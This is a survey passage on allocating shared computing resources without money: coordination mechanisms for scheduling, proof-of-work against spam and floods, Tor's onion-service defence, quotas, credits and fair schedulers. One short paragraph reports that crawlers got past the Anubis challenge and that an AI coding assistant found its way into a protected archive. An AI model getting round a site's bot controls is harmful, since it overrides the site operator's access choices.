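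Christodoulou and colleagues add tiny delays so that no job's owner is ever indifferent between two machines. Each machine releases results only at times that end in its own digit. In their example with nine machines, a job on machine 8 that is ready at 1.362 comes out at 1.368. The designer can make these delays as small as they like, so they barely slow the schedule.

The owner of the longest job now has only one best machine, whatever the others do, because that job always runs first. Given that choice, the owner of the second-longest job also has one best machine, and so on, so there is only one equilibrium. The table shows how it arises for the five jobs, with finishing times in hours and the tiny delays left out.

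| Owner and job | Finish on machine 1 | Finish on machine 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 1, by the tiny delay |
| Bill, 3 hours | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Carol, 2 hours | 5 | 5 | 1, by the tiny delay |
| Dan, 2 hours | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Ed, 2 hours | 7 | 7 | 1, by the tiny delay |

The makespan is again 7 hours. The 6-hour schedule puts the two long jobs on one machine and the three short ones on the other, but Bill would leave his machine. His job would run after Ann's and finish at hour 6. If he moved it to the other machine, it would run before the short ones and finish at hour 3.

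The owners' choices produce the same schedule as a central longest-first scheduler. The price of anarchy is therefore the approximation ratio of longest-first, 4/3 − 1/(3m). The paper conjectures that no coordination mechanism can do better. If some machines are faster than others for every job, the same policy has a price of anarchy between 1.54 and 1.58.

Another way to avoid ties is to let one machine run its shortest job first and the other its longest. With up to three jobs, this always gives the best schedule, but with four it may not. Suppose the jobs take 2.1, 2, 1 and 0.9 hours. The longest goes to the longest-first machine, and the owners of the other three all prefer the shortest-first machine, where the last job finishes after 3.9 hours, compared with 3 hours in the best schedule.

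### Machines that suit some jobs better than others

A job may run quickly on a machine with the right hardware or data and very slowly elsewhere. Suppose Ann's job takes 1 hour on machine P and 10 on machine Q, while Bill's takes 10 on P and 1 on Q. If Ann is on Q and Bill is on P, both need 10 hours. Under longest-first, neither gains by moving. If Ann moved to P, her one-hour job would wait for Bill's and finish after 11 hours, and Bill would face the same delay on Q. This is true however long the slow times are, so longest-first has no limit on its price of anarchy.

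Shortest-first solves this example, because Ann's job would run first on P. But in general its price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of machines. *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling* (Caragiannis, 2011) cites a proof by Azar, Jain and Mirrokni that this growth is unavoidable if each machine runs jobs without interruption and schedules them using only their running times on that machine.

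A policy can do better if it also uses each job's *inefficiency*, which is the job's time on this machine divided by its time on its fastest machine. Ann's job has an inefficiency of 10 on Q and 1 on P. Azar, Jain and Mirrokni used this information to design a policy whose price of anarchy grows only like log m. But under their policy there may be no equilibrium, and owners may then keep switching machines forever.

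Caragiannis lets machines interrupt jobs and stand idle on purpose, so that they can hold back the results of badly placed jobs. In a small version of one of his policies, if a machine has jobs that take a and b hours, the result of each appears after

√(inefficiency × 2(a² + ab + b²)) hours.

On Q, Ann's job is ready after 10 hours, but she gets the result only after √(10 × 2 × 100) ≈ 44.7 hours. If she moves to P, where Bill's 10-hour job is running, she gets it after √(2 × 111) ≈ 14.9 hours, so she moves. Bill would now wait 47.1 hours on P, so he moves to Q. Each then has a machine to themselves and gets a result after √2 ≈ 1.4 hours. The policy still delays results that are ready after 1 hour, but both owners are far better off than when they were stuck waiting 10 hours. With m machines, the full version of the policy replaces the square root with a higher root that depends on log m.

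*An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2016) generalised this formula and used better coefficients. The table compares the policies. "Names" are labels that let a machine tell identical jobs apart.

| Policy | Price of anarchy grows like | Always an equilibrium? | Needs names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-first | no limit | no | yes |
| Shortest-first | m | yes | yes |
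| Azar, Jain and Mirrokni, without interruptions | log m | no | yes |
| Azar, Jain and Mirrokni, with interruptions | (log m)² | yes | yes |
| Caragiannis, first policy | log m | yes | yes |
| Caragiannis, second policy | log m / log log m | not known | no |
| Caragiannis, third policy (the formula above) | (log m)² | yes | no |
| Caragiannis and Fanelli | log m | yes | no |

The last policy also has an equilibrium within a constant factor of the optimum, however many machines there are. This helps an operator who can suggest that equilibrium as the starting assignment, since nobody will then want to leave it. If owners start elsewhere and keep moving to better machines one at a time, they always reach some equilibrium.

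Little room for improvement remains in the worst case. Abed and Huang proved that no deterministic coordination mechanism can have a price of anarchy that grows more slowly than log m / log log m. Caragiannis's second policy matches this bound, and Caragiannis and Fanelli's comes within a factor of log log m of it. These growth rates leave out constant factors, so an operator with ten machines can't use them to choose a policy.

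The policies also depend on information that owners may have reason to falsify. A machine can measure a job's running time on itself but not on other machines. If Ann claimed that her job would take 10 hours on any machine, Q would treat it as well placed and release her result after 14.1 hours instead of 44.7. She would then have no reason to move to P, where she would wait at least 14.1 hours if Bill's job was there too.

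## Can users pay with computation?

Added delay does little to deter senders of junk mail, who don't mind if their advertisements arrive an hour late. Junk mail is profitable because each extra message costs almost nothing to send, so another approach is to make senders use some computing time on every message. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993), first presented at a 1992 conference, proposed this.

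### A puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check

Under Dwork and Naor's proposal, now called *proof of work*, each message carries the answer to a puzzle. Solving the puzzle should take moderate effort, such as 10 seconds of computing, while checking the answer should take perhaps a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand puzzles together should take about as much computing as solving them one by one, so that bulk senders gain no advantage.

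Their simplest puzzle is to find a square root modulo a large prime p, where only the remainder after division by p counts. With p = 23, for example, 6 is a square root of 13, because 6² = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. The recipient can check an answer with one multiplication, but the sender needs about a thousand to find it when p has 1,024 binary digits.

Adam Back later invented *hashcash*, which became the best-known scheme. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it.

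1. The sender's computer writes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number into a short text.
2. It computes the hash of this text. If the hash doesn't start with the required number of zeros, it changes the number and tries again.
3. When it succeeds, it sends the text along with the message.
4. The recipient's computer computes the hash once, checks the zeros, the address and the time, and rejects any text it has seen before.

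If the hash must start with 20 zeros, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and each further zero doubles the work.

Dwork and Naor also planned exemptions. Recipients could list friends whose messages needed no puzzle. For welcome bulk mail, such as a conference's letters to applicants, trusted agents would know a shortcut for solving the puzzles and use it for a fee.

### From seconds to a daily limit

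A day has 86,400 seconds, so a 10-second puzzle limits a machine to 8,640 messages a day. If Ann sends 60 a day, her computer spends 10 minutes on puzzles. A bulk sender needs 116 machines doing nothing else to send a million a day. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, estimated that such a machine cost at most $1 a day to buy, power and connect. The table shows what this means for three puzzles. Laurie and Clayton proposed the two harder ones.

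| Puzzle | Limit per machine per day | Computing for Ann's 60 messages | Machines for a million messages | Cost per bulk message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 10 minutes | 116 | 0.012 cents |
| 43 seconds | 2,000 | 43 minutes | 500 | 0.05 cents |
| 346 seconds | 250 | 5.8 hours | 4,000 | 0.4 cents |

Spammers were then charging advertisers between 0.001 and 0.03 cents per message, so a 10-second puzzle would have ruined only the cheapest of them.

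### The spam debate

Laurie and Clayton arrived at 43 seconds by asking what would make spam unprofitable. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message and might do so again. If 0.003% of messages led to a sale, an advertiser would then pay about $33 per sale, which is worthwhile for mortgage leads worth $50. At 0.1 cents per message, a spammer must send 2,000 messages a day from each machine to cover its $1 daily cost and earn another $1. A 43-second puzzle for each message limits a machine to about that number.

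But spammers can also steal computing time. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers control a million hijacked computers, known as a *botnet*. To cut spam from 47 billion messages a day to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, the puzzle must limit each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, so it must take 346 seconds per message.

Excluding mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted, the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, uncomfortably close to 250. The 43-second puzzle leaves more room, but spammers would buy fast machines, and an honest sender's computer might be four times slower and manage only 500 messages a day.

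Laurie and Clayton counted the messages that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday. The average was 60, but 1.56% of customers sent more than four times that number and 0.62% sent more than eight times. These customers could not have solved enough puzzles in a day. Many people also turn on their computers only when they want to write, and hourly limits would have inconvenienced 13% of customers under the harder puzzle and 5% under the easier one. A mail program could reduce this harm by working through its queue overnight, so the hourly figures probably overstate it.

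Clayton restated the problem years later in a mailing-list discussion, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*. A puzzle that honest senders have the computing power to solve hardly affects spammers, because "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys". According to a commentary on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

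Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that senders need not all face the same puzzle. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, developed the idea with two levels of difficulty. Every new address starts with a hard puzzle, because more than 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious. After several clean messages the address gets an easy puzzle, but one detected spam message brings back the hard one for a while. Liu simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. Spammers averaged 349 seconds per puzzle and honest senders averaged 52.

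This meets Laurie and Clayton's target for spammers, but at 52 seconds per message, an honest sender of 480 messages a day would still need almost seven hours of computing. Most of the improvement comes from the filter, which would remove 99% of the spam even without puzzles. Liu notes that such models assume everyone adopts the scheme at once, which rarely happens. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes a simpler variant that needs no reputations and requires work only for messages that a filter flags as suspicious.

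### Work as a bid

In these schemes, every message with a correct answer gets through. When capacity is scarce, a router can instead run the all-pay auction that Hartline and Roughgarden suggest, in which users bid computing time. According to *CAPoW* (2023), Wang and Reiter studied auctions in which clients bid by solving puzzles, and Parno and colleagues designed a system that gives priority to users who use more processor time.

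Suppose Ann and Bill want the same slot, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A value of 10 means that the slot is worth 10 seconds of computing. In equilibrium, a user with value v computes for v²/20 seconds. To see why, suppose Ann does as much work as a user with value z would. She then wins with probability z/10, so her average gain is

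v · z/10 − z²/20,

which is largest when z = v.

If Ann's value is 10 and Bill's is 4, she works for 5 seconds and he works for 0.8. Ann gets the slot, and 4.2 of its value is left after subtracting both users' work. On average, the winner's value is 6.7, and the two users' work uses up 3.3, half of that value. With n users, the fraction used up is (n − 1)/n, or 90% for ten users. A lottery would yield 5 on average and require no work.

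As with other burned payments, the auction can still beat a lottery when a few users need the slot far more than the rest. In theory, the user with the greatest need wins, but the auction often wastes a lot of work.

### The same puzzle at different prices

This prediction assumes that a second of computing is the same burden for everyone, or at least that the operator knows each user's burden. In practice, the burden varies enormously. Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a fast PC could take an hour or more on a handheld Palm Pilot. If Ann had the Palm Pilot and Bill had the PC, he could outbid her even if she were willing to compute for 300 times as long.

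Computers differ much more in processor speed than in how fast they fetch data from memory. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) therefore proposes a puzzle that consists mostly of fetching data from memory. A television set-top box took only about four times as long to solve it as a workstation whose processor ran 13 times as fast.

Such puzzles narrow the gap between two machines, but they do not help someone with one machine compete against someone with 100,000. Kadianakis, Perry and colleagues (2020), in *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits*, put the upfront cost of a botnet at about $400 for 500 computers and $36,000 for 100,000. That is 80 or 36 cents per computer, whereas Laurie and Clayton had budgeted $500 to buy one. The owners of the hijacked computers also pay for the electricity. An auction in computing time therefore favours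 whoever gets computing most cheaply, and that may be a criminal with a botnet.

### Tor's defence of onion services

Kadianakis and colleagues made these estimates while designing a defence for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by relaying their traffic through several computers. An *onion service* is a website or other server that people can reach only through Tor, which hides the server's location too. An onion service cannot see its visitors' addresses, so when someone floods it with requests, it cannot block the source or give each source its own queue, as fair queueing does. The defence, which Tor introduced in August 2023, works as an all-pay auction with a suggested bid:

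1. The service publishes a suggested amount of work, which is zero unless the service is overloaded.
2. Each visitor's computer decides how much work to do and sends the proof with its request.
3. The service answers the requests with the most work first. If the queue gets too long, the service discards the half with the least work.
4. Every five minutes, the service raises its suggestion if requests that followed it are still failing or waiting. If the queue is nearly empty, it cuts the suggestion by a third.
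5. A visitor's computer that gets no answer tries again with more work.

An attacker must fill the service's whole capacity to shut everyone out. Kadianakis and colleagues estimated that a service could handle about 150 requests a second. An attacker with 500 computers can therefore put at most 500/150 ≈ 3.3 seconds of work into each request, and a visitor with a similar computer gets ahead by working slightly longer. The table shows this calculation for three attackers and for a phone that is ten times slower.

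| Attacker's computers | Work needed on a similar computer | Work needed on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 | 3.3 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 100,000 | 11 minutes | 1.9 hours |

These times are probably too short, because Kadianakis and colleagues expected real services to handle fewer requests. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services* (2026) describes a flood of well under 150 requests a second that left a test service unable to answer new requests for 15.6 hours on average. The design is meant to stop single attackers and small botnets, and Kadianakis and colleagues say large botnets require other tools. In *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services*, pavel (2023) writes that the puzzle takes 5 to 30 milliseconds at first and up to about a minute during an attack.

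Liu and Camp's proposal to set different amounts of work for different visitors would not work here, because a service cannot send a visitor their own puzzle before the first request, and Tor's anonymity prevents it from tracking reputations. Every visitor sees the same suggested amount of work, and Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, showed on the live network that attackers can drive it up for everyone. The suggested amount also reveals roughly how busy a service is, which can help someone observing network traffic identify the hidden server.

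The suggested effort responds to load, and in one surge it rose from 22 to 46 within about five minutes. The Tor Project says that it is very hard to measure how many attacks the defence has prevented, and that it tested the defence only on a small scale to avoid burdening the network. Some operators still consider the defence worthwhile. SecureDrop's *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface* explains that new installations of SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, turn it on by default.

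### Puzzles for AI crawlers

Many websites now use proof of work against crawlers, programs that collect pages for AI companies. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Requests from OpenAI's GPTBot rose by 147% in the year to July 2025, and those from one of Meta's crawlers by 843%. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700. Websites therefore pay to serve these crawlers and get little in return.

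Anubis, a program that sits in front of a website, makes each new visitor's browser solve a puzzle much like hashcash's. The browser then gets a temporary pass that works from the same internet address. The puzzle is like a fixed price rather than an auction, since everyone who solves it gets in.

The puzzles are easy because human visitors won't wait long. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a similar system whose puzzles take a browser one to two seconds. It estimates that solving 100,000 of them would take several days of computing, which would cost only a few dollars at Laurie and Clayton's rate of $1 per machine per day. The paper nevertheless argues that the puzzles make large-scale attacks far less feasible. A crawler can also run dedicated code that solves the puzzle much faster than a script on a web page, so the visitors the site wants to welcome spend the most computing time on each puzzle.

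In 2025, the software hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had begun to get past Anubis (shared by moelf as *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*). *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that found a way in when Zakaria asked it to read the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive, which Anubis protects. A crawler that solves the puzzle has done the required computation, so getting through is not in itself a failure of Anubis. The important question is whether the required computation makes crawlers send fewer requests, which neither report measures.

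Anubis's documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods, such as fingerprinting, which recognises automated visitors by technical details of their browsers and connections, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode, like Gardner-Stephen's proposal for email, gives puzzles only to suspicious visitors.

A puzzle can also make it more expensive to pose as many visitors. A crawler that keeps changing addresses can still overwhelm a site that limits requests from each address. With Anubis, a crawler that uses 10,000 addresses has to solve 10,000 puzzles. At two seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours of computing, which costs 23 cents at Laurie and Clayton's rate.

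## Can limits on repeated requests take the place of money?

Nobody benefits from the computing a user does to solve a puzzle, or from a delay. But if the same users come back every day, an operator can instead require those who get a slot now to give up later requests. Ann gets the slot today and gives it up on a later day when Bill can use it, so Bill benefits from her loss, as he would if she paid him.

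### Ten days and two urgent claims

Suppose Ann and Bill want the same slot every day for ten days. The slot is usually worth 1 to each, but each has an independent 20% chance every day of an urgent job that makes it worth 10. If the operator could see which jobs were urgent and give them priority, the total value over ten days would average 42.4. A daily coin toss would average 28. Asking them whether their jobs are urgent would do no better than the coin toss, because both would say "urgent" every day.

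Now suppose the operator makes each user say "urgent" on exactly two of the ten days, the number of urgent days each should expect. If only one user says it, that user gets the slot. Otherwise, a coin flip decides. Whatever Bill says, saying "urgent" raises Ann's chance of getting the slot by ½, from 0 to ½ if he says it too and from ½ to 1 if he doesn't. That increase is worth 5 to her on an urgent day and 0.5 on an ordinary one, so she uses her two claims on urgent days first.

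The table shows one possible run, in which Bill has three urgent days but only two claims.

| Day | Urgent for | Who says "urgent" | Average value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bill | Bill | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Ann | Ann | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | both | both | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | Bill | nobody | 5.5 | 10 |
| The other six | nobody | nobody | 6 | 6 |

The total is 41.5 out of a possible 46, while a daily coin toss would have averaged 32.5. In other runs, a user with fewer than two urgent days has to waste a claim on an ordinary day. All of the loss comes from such mismatches, which affect a smaller share of days as the number of days grows.

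| Rule | Claims per user | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Daily coin toss | – | 66% |
| Quota over 10 days | 2 | 90% |
| Quota over 100 days | 20 | 97% |
| Quota over 1,000 days | 200 | 99% |

### Why quotas work in general

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, journal version 2007) that this works for almost any joint decision that the same agents face many times. The five networks could use it if they had to vote on configurations many times. The designer picks a target rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule gives one agent a higher expected value without giving another a lower one. Each agent must then report each kind of preference as often as it is expected to occur, and the designer applies the target rule to the reports.

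Honest reporting is in Ann's interest because the target rule is efficient. If she could gain by swapping her reports between two days, she could do so without hurting Bill, who would face the same mix of reports as before. The target rule would then not have been efficient.

With K decisions, the quotas force agents to lie in a fraction of order 1/√K of them, and the loss shrinks at least that fast as K grows. An agent who is as truthful as the quotas allow gets close to her target value whatever the others do, so every equilibrium comes close to the target. With three or more agents, two could time their claims to hurt a third. The rule therefore checks whether the others' reports look unrelated to the third agent's, and replaces those that don't with random draws.

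Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) claimed that agents would lie as rarely as the quotas permit. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, showed that this can fail when there are three or more kinds of report. Suppose Ann must name each of the machines P, Q and R as her favourite once in three days, and her true favourites are P, P and Q. She could lie once and report P, R, Q. But if R, unlike Q, is useless to her on the second day and nearly as good as Q on the third, she will prefer to lie twice and report P, Q, R. With t kinds of report, she may lie up to t − 1 times as often as necessary, but the share of her reports that are lies still becomes negligible over many decisions.

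Quotas also get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about two-party trade, provided the parties trade often. A seller might happen to value every item highly and lose by taking part, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let her withdraw at the end from all the trades at once. If she could withdraw from single trades, she might misreport on purpose and then cancel the ones that went badly.

### What the operator has to know

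The operator needs to know how often each user's jobs are urgent. If asked, users would have a reason to exaggerate, since everyone would like a larger quota. Past records are a better guide, but users who expect the operator to use these records have a reason to inflate them too. The theorem also assumes that needs are independent across users and from one decision to the next.

Quotas show the operator which days matter most to Ann. Like any rule without payments, they don't show whether her urgent days matter more to her than Bill's do to him, but the operator doesn't need to know that.

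Users must also care about later days nearly as much as about today. In the ten-day example, the average surplus is the same whether patient users know their urgent days in advance or find out each morning. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, point out that impatient users are more vulnerable because a rival could use up its high reports in the early days, which count most for everyone. They split time into cycles with a fresh quota in each. A cycle must be long enough for luck to even out and short enough that its last day is worth almost as much as its first.

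### Credits instead of quotas

Quotas are clumsy when users' values can take many levels. The operator can instead give users credits, called *artificial currency*, to bid with. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2017), in *From Monetary to Non-Monetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, gave a general method for turning a one-time mechanism that uses money into a repeated one that uses credits. The operator estimates what each user would spend if the credits were money, gives them about that many credits at the start, and runs the original mechanism every period.

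Suppose Ann and Bill bid credits in a second-price auction every day for 100 days, and winning is worth either 1 or 10 to each of them on a given day. If both bid their true values, each spends 0.68 credits a day on average, so each starts with a budget of 68 credits. If Ann instead bids 10 every day, she spends 1.8 credits a day on average and runs out after about 38 days. She gets a total value of about 95, compared with about 210 if she bids honestly.

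The recipe needs only samples of users' values, not the full distribution, and takes about twice as much computing as the original mechanism. As the number of periods T grows, both the lost surplus and the gain from lying approach zero. *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* gives another version that uses an all-pay auction. Because users bid credits, the losers' bids don't waste real resources as they would if users bid computing time.

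Honesty is only approximately the best strategy here. According to *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024), when values come from a finite list, the loss per period is of order 1/T, while a user may gain up to order √(log T/T) by lying. For 1,000 periods, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 0.001 and the possible gain from lying is 0.08. The paper also proves that if honesty has to be exactly best, the loss for such values is generally of order 1/√T, so the recipe in effect allows some incentive to lie in return for a smaller loss.

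### Promises of future service

In Balseiro and colleagues' mechanism, the operator promises each user an average future value and updates that promise over time. The operator gives the slot to the user with the highest weighted report. A higher report raises a user's chance of getting the slot today but lowers their promised value, which lowers their weight on later days. Myerson's formula determines how far the promised value must fall, just as it determines payments when money is allowed.

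In the example with urgent jobs, the operator can do something similar with a single running debt. Each time a user says "urgent", they owe the other user two quiet days, meaning days when neither says "urgent". Debts in opposite directions cancel. On a quiet day, the slot goes to whoever is owed a day, or is decided by a coin toss if nobody is. A user who gives up a quiet day loses half a chance of a slot worth 1, so they lose 1 in total for each claim. That is more than the 0.5 Ann would gain by claiming on an ordinary day, and much less than the 5 she gains on an urgent one. Patient users will therefore be honest, and the operator loses nothing by settling the debts, because a quiet day's slot is worth the same to both users.

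This stops working if everyone knows which day is the last. A debt from that day has no consequence, so both users say "urgent" and neither settles an earlier debt. Claiming urgency on the day before then has no consequence either, and the same reasoning removes the incentive to be honest on every earlier day. The operator can prevent this by taking no reports on the last few days and using them to settle what users owe.

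Blanchard and Jaillet found that both effects hold in general. Ties let the operator reward or punish a user with little loss, so when ties are common and there is no fixed end, the loss becomes exponentially small as users become more patient. With a fixed end, the loss cannot shrink faster than 1/T. If values are spread smoothly, near-ties work almost as well, since giving the slot to Bill, who values it at 7.9, instead of Ann, who values it at 8, loses only 0.1.

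To compare the rates, let β be the value of a slot tomorrow relative to the same slot today. A system that runs forever with β = 0.99 behaves roughly like one that runs for T = 1/(1 − β) = 100 periods.

| Rule | Values | Is honesty best? | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | finite list | as far as the quotas allow | 1/√T |
| Credits | finite list | approximately | 1/T |
| Promises, Balseiro and colleagues, two users | spread smoothly | yes | 1/T |
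| Promises, Blanchard and Jaillet, fixed end | any bounded values | yes | between 1/√T and 1/T |

Balseiro and colleagues proved that no mechanism can beat their rate for two users with smoothly spread values. Their guarantee for three or more users was much weaker, but Blanchard and Jaillet extended the fast rate to any number. Both papers assume that everyone knows the distributions, that these never change, and that the operator must keep its promises. A drawback of the two-user rule is that once the operator's promise to a user falls below a certain level, it stops using the reports and hands out the slot with fixed chances from then on.

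### Users whose needs come in bursts

Most computer systems do not track such promises and instead apply max-min fairness afresh in every period. Suppose a cluster has 12 machines. Ann can use all of them every hour, while Bill needs none for three hours and then wants 12. In the fourth hour each gets 6, because the rule ignores past use. Over the four hours Ann uses 42 machine-hours and Bill uses 6.

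One correction is to apply max-min fairness to the totals so far. Bill then gets all 12 machines in the fourth hour, and if he keeps asking, Ann gets nothing for three hours. That seems harsh, since the machines she used would otherwise have stood idle. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) therefore studies a version that guarantees each user some fraction of an equal share every period. If the fraction is one half, Ann keeps 3 machines in the fourth hour and Bill gets 9.

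Fikioris and colleagues proved that when past use counts and there is only one resource, users never gain by exaggerating their needs, because machines they receive but can't use still count against them. Users can, however, gain by asking for too little. Fikioris and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Freeman and others, in which three users share 8 machines for three hours, with no guaranteed share. Ann wants 8 every hour, Bill wants 8 in the first and third, and Carol wants 8 in the second.

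| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | Ann 4, Bill 4 | Ann 2, Carol 6 | Ann 3, Bill 5 | 9 |
| Ann asks for nothing in hour 1 | Bill 8 | Ann 4, Carol 4 | Ann 6, Bill 2 | 10 |

If Ann stays away in the first hour, she looks poorer and takes machines from Carol in the second. In the third hour, the rule makes up her deficit with Bill. But if Bill doesn't come back, she gets 14 machine-hours by being honest and 12 by lying, so she has to know the others' future needs to know whether lying will help.

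Such a lie can never raise a user's total by more than half. The proof shows that the combined gains from Ann's lie, over all users who benefit, are at most what Ann would have received by being honest. Whenever Ann gains, some other user gains at least as much, as Bill does here by getting 10 instead of 9, so Ann's gain is at most half of her honest total. In the worst known cases, the lie multiplies the user's total by √2, a gain of about 41%.

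With several resources, the rule equalises users' total use of their dominant resources. The limit becomes 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how much more a resource matters to the liar than to others, and this can be much worse than one half. Users still never gain by exaggerating if everyone needs some of every resource, but they can if some users need only a few.

### Two schedulers that remember

*Stateful DRF*, by Sadok, Campista and Costa, changes Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) to account for past use. It first calculates each user's *commitment*, a running average of how far the user has exceeded an equal share, with older use counting for less. Users with large commitments then wait until the others have caught up. If the equal share is 3 processors and a user's commitment is 1, the user is still entitled to 2.

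They prove that this is strategyproof even when users care about the future. Intuitively, using an extra machine now lowers a user's later entitlements by less than one machine in total, so giving up a machine the user needs today isn't worth it.

Fikioris and colleagues object that the rule barely takes the past into account, since one period's use never reduces a later period's entitlement by more than a quarter of the amount used. They are right about short bursts. If the average reaches back about twelve days, Ann's three hours of heavy use would hardly change Bill's share. But if she had used the whole cluster for months, her commitment would be close to 6, and Bill would get 9 machines and she would get 3.

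In simulations with a month of records from a Google cluster, covering about 32 million tasks from 627 users, the rule cut users' average waiting time by up to 21% compared with ordinary DRF. The cut was 21% when the simulated cluster was half as large as the original's average use, and 14% when it was as large as that average. A memory of about twelve days worked best, while one of several months gained only 3 to 7% and one of a few seconds made no difference.

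*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) uses credits instead. Users donate the capacity they don't need and earn credits when others borrow it. When demand exceeds capacity, the scheduler favours users with more credits. Bill would earn credits while he was idle and spend them during his burst. In tests on production workloads, Karma greatly reduced the differences in performance between users without leaving useful capacity idle.

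### Hoarders, newcomers and false names

A user could save credits for months and then outbid everyone for weeks. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer show in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* that, whatever the others do, a user in their credit auction can still secure at least half of their *ideal utility*. This is what the user would get if they could pick their favourite days up to their fair share. With ten users like Ann, the ideal is 1 per day, since a user's tenth of the days could all be urgent ones. The guarantee is therefore 0.5, while a lottery gives each user 0.28. With only two users, the guarantee is 1.15, less than the 1.4 a lottery gives.

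Long jobs make hoarding more harmful, because one winning bid can block the resource for many periods. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) sets a minimum price per period for long jobs. If that price is too high, users together don't have enough credits to keep the resource in use.

Credits that users get only once also run out, which doesn't suit a system with no planned end. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) describes systems that keep the total number of credits constant, either because users transfer credits directly to each other or because the operator returns the credits it collects. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users earn credits by yielding to others. The 2022 paper criticises the method of Gorokh and colleagues because an operator must know users' private preferences to decide how many credits to give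 them.

Newcomers are a problem for any rule based on totals. Suppose Ann and Bill have each used 6,000 machine-hours when Carol joins. If she starts from zero and can use all 12 machines, she gets them for 500 hours, or about three weeks. Starting her at the average would avoid this, but a heavy user could still gain by returning under a new name. Starting her at the highest total would remove that incentive but put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Counting old use for less over time, as Stateful DRF does, reduces both the gain from a new name and the disadvantage to honest newcomers.

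These rules don't stop a user from holding several names. With two names, Ann would have four urgent claims in ten days instead of two. Quotas and credits therefore work much better on a company's own cluster, where the operator knows who everyone is, than on an open website.

Users' needs can also change over time. Blanchard and Jaillet expect their method can handle regular seasons by treating each full season as a unit, but they leave open the case where needs depend on what users received earlier. One answer is to use rules that require less information. Under a simple form of max-min fairness, each user either requests a resource or doesn't, and it goes to the requester who has had it least often. Onyeze, Banerjee and colleagues proved that there is no Nash equilibrium in which users request the resource whenever its value to them exceeds a fixed threshold. But if all users are alike,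 they can adjust their requests based on their own past rate of success, and then nobody gains by switching to a fixed threshold. Users can do much better this way than they could guarantee against hostile rivals.

*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) extends credits to goods that several users enjoy at once, such as a shared dataset that a cluster keeps in fast memory. The users together spend at least one credit each time the operator provides the good, so the number of credits limits how often the operator can provide it. Cai and colleagues (2026) add a small free stake for every user on every item in their play-money rule, so a user who has bet the whole budget on some items still has some chance of getting the others.
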